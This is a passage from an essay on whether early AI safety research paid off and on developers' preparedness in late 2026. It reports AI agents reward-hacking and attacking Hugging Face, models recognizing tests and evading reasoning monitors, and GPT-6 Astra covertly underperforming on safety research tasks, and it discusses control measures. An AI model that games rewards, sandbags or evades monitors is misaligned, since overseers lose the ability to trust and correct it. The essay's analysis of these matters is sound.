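An early start helps only if the results still apply to the machines people eventually build. Ord predicted in 2014 that recruiting would be far more valuable than early research, and by 2026 there was a record to check his prediction against. Early work was worth doing early if developers now use it and nobody else would have produced it soon afterwards, for example within a year.

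### Theory for ideal agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) committed more heavily to early theory than anyone else. According to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Yudkowsky, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations," the mathematical theory of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason.

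Textbook models place an agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game, with one fixed channel for incoming information and another for outgoing actions. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It runs on a computer that somebody can unplug, and it is too small to hold a complete model of a world that contains it. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" therefore treat the line between agent and environment as depending on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses don't include the true one. In that situation, an ordinary Bayesian reasoner, which shifts its confidence toward the hypotheses that predict best, may never settle on sensible beliefs.

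Few other people were working on such questions, so this theory would probably not have appeared elsewhere for a long time. But no leading developer has reported using it to train or test models.

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme, which sought a way to build AI without relying on gradient descent. Gradient descent trains today's leading models by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce their errors. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed." He didn't know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He also wrote that they had been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. He was describing only the 2017 programme, and MIRI continued to support agent foundations.

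The failure is a good example of nearsightedness. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the same year that MIRI began looking for an alternative to the way such models learn. MIRI also kept most of this research private by default, so outsiders had little to build on when it gave up. The institute spent slightly more than $7.4 million on all its work in 2020.

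By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In a poll of most of its researchers the previous autumn, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. In June MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such research could produce significant results in the time available. In December MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research.

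Some people thought the institute gave up too soon. A commenter on the strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Similarly, late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, and then Einstein solved the problem quickly with different concepts. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, also disagreed with the institute. She thought it was best at research, and that regulators needed technical work on safety standards more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

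MIRI's record doesn't refute Soares's claim that some research takes 25 years. A programme that began in 2013 and needed that long would have finished in 2038, so its lack of results by 2024 is weak evidence about what it would have found. But such long timelines also make the work hard to defend, because donors may be unable to tell slow success from failure for decades. Soares gave up on the 2017 programme after less than four years.

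### Problems that researchers could test

A different group started from the machines that already existed. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five ways in which a machine-learning system could do unintended harm. They wrote that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss such accidents, and that doing so could lead to needless speculation. They chose problems that researchers could experiment on at once, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

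- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot must learn to bin sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, although people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out new ways of mopping, and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
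- **Distributional shift:** the robot learns its habits in one kind of building, and they turn out to be dangerous in another.

Side effects show why it is easier to list problems than solutions. A designer can't name in advance everything a robot mustn't break. If the designer penalized any change to the surroundings, the robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead penalize only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but that fails when doing nothing is itself harmful, as when the robot is carrying a heavy box and suddenly stops. The designer could also penalize influence, measured by how much information the robot's choices carry about what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes hardly counts, because the robot can only press it or not press it.

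*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report from Google DeepMind, still used Amodei and colleagues' list to introduce the safety problems of AI. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on one of the listed problems, scalable oversight. Another, reward hacking, was mostly what OpenAI's agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei and colleagues had expected such problems to grow because developers were turning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and were building more complex and more autonomous agents.

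People working ten years ahead described reward hacking correctly without knowing what the later systems would look like, but this didn't prevent it. A company whose chief scientists had known about reward hacking for a decade still built agents that did it on a large scale.

Some of the problems on the list would have been studied without them. Machine-learning researchers had already studied safe exploration and distributional shift extensively, but had done much less on side effects and reward hacking. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, later one of Bostrom's critics, had called for ways to formalize Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people. They had in mind systems that plan by explicit logical steps, whereas today's leading models learn from data. Their work is a small example of the problem sceptics warn about, that early safety research may not fit the systems that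 are eventually built.

### Learning from human preferences

The early safety research that developers use most is a method of training AI on human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that people often recognize what they want without being able to define it. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, and a robot trained on a rough formula may satisfy it but ruin the egg. The paper cites Bostrom's book among its reasons for concern about this mismatch.

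The method repeats three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and a computer records short clips of what it does.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to predict such choices, and the system trains to earn the reward that it predicts.

The predictor gives each moment of a clip a score, and adds up the scores to get a total, R. It then turns the totals for clips A and B into a probability:

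chance that the person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A has a total of 2 and B a total of 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people keep choosing B, its total rises. Because people make careless mistakes, the paper assumes that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

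Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. The system never saw the real score, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its behaviour. The robots learned from 700 comparisons, which took a person three to five seconds each, or between 35 minutes and an hour in total. The researchers also used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had a good formula for scoring.

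The paper's main contribution was to make an existing idea work with modern neural networks. It cites more than a dozen earlier studies of learning from ratings, rankings or preferences, and its algorithm follows the same basic approach as one from 2012. The earlier algorithm was used on far simpler tasks and relied on comparisons of whole attempts. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

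OpenAI then applied the method to language. A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions. To change this, people first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's own answers. A reward predictor learns from these rankings to score answers, and further training pushes the model toward answers that score well. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT followed that November. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, it now underlies every major language model.

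### Whether it helped safety or speed

A method that makes a model do what people want also makes the model easier to sell. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He stood by his 2017 reasons for it but warned against confusing progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. He also argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He thought that the more profitable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway.

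A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found its argument baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which he thought differed little from GPT-3 except in RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, with about the same effect as an extra $10 billion of spending on AI capabilities. The reply was that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, and that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

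*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, objects to reasoning like Christiano's. The company argued that speeding up AI does more damage than it seems to, even when others would soon have done the same work, and that a plausible excuse isn't enough to justify it.

If Christiano is right that RLHF was inevitable, he deserves less blame for its harm but also less credit for its benefit. If other people would have developed it a year or two later, his group brought both forward by that much. If the speedup was negligible because the method was coming anyway, the gain for safety can't have been large.

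In 2014 it was hard to see how anyone could write human values into a machine, but by 2022 the early safety work had given developers a practical way to teach a model preferences that nobody could write down. The method works only where people can tell good behaviour from bad, so it doesn't remove Bostrom's worry about a system that behaves well only while people are watching.

The critic argued that ChatGPT helped the AI race, but MIRI also saw it as one of the events that made government action on AI seem possible, because officials and the public began to take the danger seriously. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

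### Looking inside neural networks

A trained network is a very large set of numbers that no person wrote, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. In its 2017 programme, MIRI had hoped to find kinds of machine thinking that are transparent from the start. Chris Olah, joint lead author on *Concrete Problems*, instead tried to understand the opaque networks that developers were already building.

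In 2017 Olah and colleagues at Google published a way to see what a single unit in an image-recognition network responds to. They started from random noise and adjusted the picture until the unit responded as strongly as possible. By 2020, at OpenAI, Olah's team could trace how units work together. One unit that detected cars combined signals from units that detected windows in the upper part of the car and wheels in the lower part. But many units responded to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so listing what each unit responded to did not explain the network.

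Olah later co-founded Anthropic, where his team trained a second network to separate this tangled activity into "features" that each stand for one thing. In 2024 they found millions of features in a version of Claude. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every conversation.

Anthropic has since used these tools to check new models. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found features that became active when the model recognized an artificial test. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This result bears on Bostrom's concern about good behaviour in trials, which the researchers could not have settled by watching the model's answers alone. But in March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that such features were worse than a much simpler technique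 at detecting harmful requests, and gave the approach lower priority.

Early interpretability research has therefore held up better than early theory, although developers don't yet rely on it to decide whether a model is safe. Some of it would have appeared even if nobody had worried about safety. In 2013, the year before Bostrom's book, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published pictures of what a network's layers respond to, because they wanted to improve image recognition. The sustained effort to analyze networks unit by unit owes more to people worried about safety, because an engineer who only wants a network to work usually doesn't need to know how it works.

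Timing also explains much of the difference. Olah could test his ideas on working networks from the start, while MIRI's researchers had nothing to test theirs on. Many of the lessons Olah learned from networks that recognize images also applied to later networks that write text. This supports Ord's exception for research that teaches people something soon, and suggests that having a real system to test ideas on matters more than starting early.

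### People and money

In 2015 Bostrom called research on the control problem a "tiny but burgeoning field." A few years later, he told Andy Fitch in an interview that one reason he wrote *Superintelligence* was to get people to take the danger seriously, and that he thought this had been achieved. According to Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom now wanted to recruit very good researchers and direct the attention somewhere useful. He also hoped that AI developers and the people worried about AI would become one community. If developers felt that critics were painting them as villains, they might band together and deny that there was any risk.

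Estimates of the field's size depend on the counting method. Stephen McAleese, who adds up full-time staff at each organization, counted about 400 people in 2022, including 300 in technical work, and about 1,100 in 2025, including 600 in technical work. That is growth of roughly 40% a year, well above most of the rates that Ord's argument requires, but some of it may come from finding groups that the earlier count missed. The method also leaves out people who do useful safety work outside these organizations, and headcounts are a poor measure of the number of ideas. If the commenter on MIRI's update was right, at most one in twenty of the people in the 2022 count had tried an original approach.

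Funding is harder to compare because nobody has used one method throughout. Musk's $10 million in 2015 was a single gift for several years of research. Open Philanthropy alone spent $80 million in 2021, on policy as well as technical work, and in 2025 it offered about $40 million over five months for technical research. MIRI's budget did not grow with the field. The institute spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, according to MIRI (2024). Of the roughly $6.4 million it had received by December 2020, more than two-thirds came from Open Philanthropy. Because the field depends so much on Open Philanthropy, it could shrink quickly if that donor withdrew its support.

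People who joined the field early later held useful positions. Leike ran Superalignment with Sutskever. Christiano, who worked on both *Concrete Problems* and preference learning, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. MIRI helped set up shared offices and other support for Redwood Research, which later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody in 2021 could have planned for that investigation, but Redwood was available when OpenAI needed help. Ord expected this kind of benefit from growing the field, and it didn't depend on anyone guessing how AI would work.

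Bostrom's early guess that the field mostly needed theorists was only partly right. Christiano came from theoretical computer science, but much of the work that developers now use also needed engineers who could train large networks.

### The rise and fall of Bostrom's institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the best-known attempt to build research capacity early. James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers at FHI for three years. The institute first worked on the ethics of human enhancement, then turned to AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to improve quickly. *Superintelligence* grew out of one chapter of a planned book about catastrophic risks.

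Ough credits the institute with producing many researchers, projects and organisations. Leike and Christiano both spent time there before they worked on preference learning. Owain Evans and two research scholars created a test of whether models answer truthfully, which major developers still used in 2025. AI Impacts began as a project of Katja Grace, Evans and others. The Centre for the Governance of AI started inside the institute and later left it. Dozens of the institute's former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

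The university froze the institute's hiring in late 2020. Staff complained of paperwork and joked about a unit called "the Oxford," equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into their account after everyone had approved it. A former manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, thought the institute had suffered badly for being uncooperative. Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticized his management. In 2023 Bostrom published, and apologized for, a racist email he had written in 1996. The university investigated and told him it did not consider him a racist. It closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the decision.

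Ord warned in 2014 that a movement can grow and then collapse. FHI later lost its place at the university, and nobody else took over some of its work. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit was offered money to extend a successful forecasting project to the whole world, but the university's rules made it too difficult to accept. Most of what the institute had built survived, though, because its people took their knowledge elsewhere.

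Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of its research was low quality and perhaps even harmful to understanding global risk. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks FHI's picture of one powerful system breaking out and taking over is outdated, since AI seems to be heading toward many systems. Ough thinks people would have invented AI governance without FHI, but later and with fewer experts. That seems fair, and a few years can matter a great deal when the work has a deadline. Asked whether the institute had been a success, Bostrom said it was too early to tell, comparing it to the French Revolution.

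### The companies that the warnings inspired

One reason for his doubt is that the warnings also reached people who wanted to build the technology. Altman praised *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In December 2015 he, Musk and others founded OpenAI. Ough suggests that Altman and other chief executives might have been less aware of the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

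The evidence about Yudkowsky is more direct. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped organize in 2010. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, so his account isn't neutral, but he was in a position to know why he started OpenAI.

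It is uncertain how much sooner AGI will come because of OpenAI. Google had already bought DeepMind when Bostrom's book appeared, and Google's researchers also invented the transformer. But Google had its own language models and did not offer the public a chatbot until competition from ChatGPT forced it to hurry. Without OpenAI, the same technology would probably have arrived, but perhaps a few years later.

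A few years of acceleration wouldn't by themselves cancel the benefit of an early start. Suppose the warnings led people to begin a 25-year safety programme ten years sooner, but also brought the dangerous system two years closer. On the invented dates used earlier to show the effect of delay, a programme that starts ten years late has a 50% chance of finishing too late. If it starts at once and the dangerous system arrives two years sooner, the chance is about 37%, so the warnings still help. But this assumes that the early years of work are as useful as the later ones, and much of the early theory has so far been of no use to developers. If only a fifth of the early work is useful, a ten-year head start adds only two years of useful work, which the faster technology cancels out.

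Founders of AI companies reply that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, so it is better for people who worry about safety to be among the first. In a May 2015 email that came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Amodei, Olah and others who left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 have made a similar case. They add that researchers can't learn how to make the most capable models safe without having them to study.

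Some evidence supports their view. Staff at OpenAI and DeepMind developed preference learning, and Anthropic produced much of the best interpretability research. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training after the break-ins of 2026, which less worried owners might not have done.

But the reply works only if a careful developer replaces a careless one. OpenAI became Google's rival without replacing it, and Anthropic then became a rival to both. In Bostrom's image of children with a bomb, each new company added a trigger. The founders of all three had read or heard the warnings, and each group could say that it was safer than the others.

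## How prepared developers and governments are in late 2026

Bostrom's claim that humanity is not ready for superintelligence is harder to check than a company's claim to be safer than its rivals, because he never described what being ready would look like. Other people have since proposed tests of readiness, but most of them apply to today's AI systems, so a developer could do well on them without knowing how to control a superintelligence.

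### Arguments that a system is safe

Writing a sound safety case is the most demanding test of a developer's preparedness. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they put the burden of proof on the builder. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI companies, which should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

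Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one such argument. Anthropic concludes that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and supports this with eight main claims. One is that the models probably have no strong ability to do harm covertly. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

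When safety claims back each other up, the total risk can be small. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has hidden misalignment, and the safeguards would stop such a model 60% of the time. The remaining risk is 0.8%. But a model that recognizes tests might pass the alignment tests and also evade the monitors. If the safeguards would stop that model only 10% of the time, the risk is 1.8%. The original 2% was probably also too low, because it depended on the tests. Anthropic admits that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, which Bostrom already feared in 2014.

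No developer has published a safety case for a superintelligence. Such a case would have to hold up even if the system understood the argument better than the people checking it and could fake some of the evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers three broader questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates, and how well existing methods manage those risks. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", much like the one that divided Bostrom from Hanson, in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early but may act too late if they wait for better evidence. The three questions are useful for judging present policy, but they don't set a level of preparation that would count as ready.

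### Grades for nine companies

The best-known report card on AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then grade each company in each area from A to F. They use absolute standards, so a company doesn't get a good grade just for beating its rivals. They also decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

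One of the areas, "existential safety," covers how companies plan to control AI far more capable than today's. The table gives the results from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
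| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The experts acknowledged some real attempts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but called them "entirely inadequate." They also questioned two of the main lines of research, interpretability and reading a model's written reasoning, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. Detection still helps a lot if somebody can stop the system in time.

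The overall grades don't show the industry becoming better prepared. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade in July than in December, and only Meta got a higher one. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported that the December edition gave Meta, DeepSeek and xAI some of the worst possible grades for existential safety.

The method has several weaknesses. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves in use. Only four of the 37 indicators concern existential safety, while ten concern how much information a company shares, so a company can earn a C+ overall without a credible plan for superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. These four companies also had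 the lowest scores, and some of their bad grades may be due more to not answering than to neglecting safety.

The grades may also be unfair to Chinese companies. Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian report on an earlier edition, notes that China regulates AI more strictly than other countries. Its companies may therefore have less reason to write the voluntary policies that earn credit in the Index. The grades also depend on the choice of experts. Russell has warned about superintelligence for years, and another panellist, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Brooks or Narayanan would probably have graded differently or objected to having a category for existential safety at all.

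These criticisms affect the ranking more than the main result. The three highest-scoring companies all answered the survey, and the experts still gave them a D or D+ for existential safety. A more serious limitation is that the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the summer's break-ins and the changes that followed.

### What the newest system cards report

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." It said the incidents it had disclosed that summer had made it less certain. The estimate was still "low" three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

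Anthropic changed its estimate when the evidence changed, which is reassuring. But the incidents had begun in April, so Anthropic was too confident in its earlier figure, and it could be too confident in the new one.

Mowshowitz reviewed the next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in November. Though often a harsh critic, he tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was low. He disputed Anthropic's assessment of AI research. Anthropic uses a threshold for how much its models speed up their own development, and in September it had said that it saw no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz argued that nobody could be confident of this after METR's November estimate, which was close to a doubling. METR was partly describing a newer internal model, so its estimate doesn't prove that the released one had crossed the threshold. The disagreement shows that Anthropic's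 safety policy depends on a quantity that people can barely measure.

OpenAI's cards contain a more worrying trend. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers have other AI systems read it for signs of bad intentions. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and sometimes wrote less when it knew it was being monitored. Astra looked safer on other measures. In a simulation of ordinary work inside OpenAI, monitors flagged it for serious misalignment about half as often as they flagged its predecessor.

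The bad result makes the good one less informative. Suppose monitors catch 80 of an older model's 100 cases of serious misbehaviour. If they flag 40 cases in a newer model, it may be misbehaving half as often, or it may be misbehaving just as often while the monitors catch only 40% of cases.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks this means developers are losing ground, because the tests are less reliable when a model recognizes them more often.

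OpenAI also found that Astra performed worse on some tasks when the instructions presented them as safety research, as Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. This is a problem for anyone who plans to leave safety research to AI.

OpenAI's own measurements suggest that it is getting harder to tell whether a model behaves well only when people are watching, as Bostrom feared. But the evidence doesn't show that Astra is plotting against its makers. One OpenAI researcher thought a simpler explanation for its poor safety work was that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse them openly.

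### Ready for the next model

People who think preparation is adequate can reply that nobody has to be ready for superintelligence yet. Developers only have to be ready for the next model, then use what they learn from it to prepare for the one after. On this view, it is unreasonable to grade a company badly for having no plan to control superintelligence, since it doesn't exist yet.

OpenAI describes such an approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. After training, a new model must pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools.

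According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have helped during the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted for days. But someone has to give the order, and in July OpenAI was slow to realize that the attacking agents were its own, so better monitoring matters more than a faster shutdown.

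The companies have also accepted delays. OpenAI's pause in September lasted eleven days, and on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting to train its next major model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In 2014 no developer had a comparable written safety policy, and few people did safety research full time.

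This is a good case that developers are better prepared for their present systems than they were even in July, but a weaker one that they will be ready for a superintelligence, because the step-by-step approach works only while tests of each model remain a good guide to the next. OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on isolation. In Bostrom's terms, the company is limiting what its systems can do because it isn't sure it has shaped their goals. He thought this could work for a time but would probably fail against a superintelligence.

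### Promises to stop

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised from 2023 not to train or release models above certain levels of ability until it had safeguards to match. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing plans and regular risk reports.

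The Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI, for example, reserved the right in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Russell complained that companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

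One serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful company pauses, a less careful one takes the lead, and the pause may leave everybody in more danger. But Amodei himself says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If every leading company promised to pause unless a competitor was close behind, each would have an excuse to continue, and none would ever pause.

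Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise. Anthropic also released new versions of its best models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. At the flotation, Amodei said that the company would not give in to commercial or political pressure, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). He may well mean it, but a binding promise is for the times when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and a six-week delay that Anthropic chose for itself doesn't show what it would do then.

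OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still requires the company to stop if it lacks adequate safeguards. This rule applies to releasing a model whose abilities reach the "High" level, and to both developing and releasing one at the "Critical" level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing their decision. The Index experts recommended removing this power. They had a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, where it is unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

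On 28 September OpenAI proposed something stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run based on reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star," because each new level of ability makes AI systems behave in ways that are hard to predict. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommended measures:

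- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalize models that exploit the remaining ones
- set limits on how often a model may recognize tests before training has to stop
- hide the model's written reasoning from the systems that score it, so that training doesn't teach it to write what they want to see
- keep records that nobody can alter, and automatically pause a run when monitors raise a serious alarm.

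The third measure is useful because it protects the evidence that monitors depend on. But the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not how the company uses or releases the finished model. By November OpenAI said it had begun using safety cases, less than two months after proposing them. OpenAI still largely judges for itself how strict they are.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

A safety case is more convincing when someone other than its author can check it. In September Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

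| Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
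| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

These groups are well qualified and do useful work, but they don't have the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that interviews with employees help evaluators find what they have overlooked. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule could easily discourage the employees with the most to report from contacting Apollo.

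Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine has a reason to be unfriendly, but the terms it criticizes are public. The article also mentions that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than their own.

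OpenAI's defence is that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Its representatives also say that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some terms do protect the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine, so readers will be able to tell whether Apollo reached a clean result without seeing the relevant evidence.

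In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they break Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed that the company was retreating from what Altman had said. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still bargaining over access that Altman had promised in public. Under the terms announced so far, OpenAI is letting evaluators in but allowing them to see less than Altman promised.

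### Limits on how far AI may go

Until late November, almost none of these commitments mentioned superintelligence directly. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The two would rather never build a superintelligence than lose human control by building one, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before exceeding each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

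To say when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI wants to use other tests together with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and doesn't depend on whether a model shows its abilities in a test.

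OpenAI's proposal also has large gaps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous through better reasoning without getting closer to the limit. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with private code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

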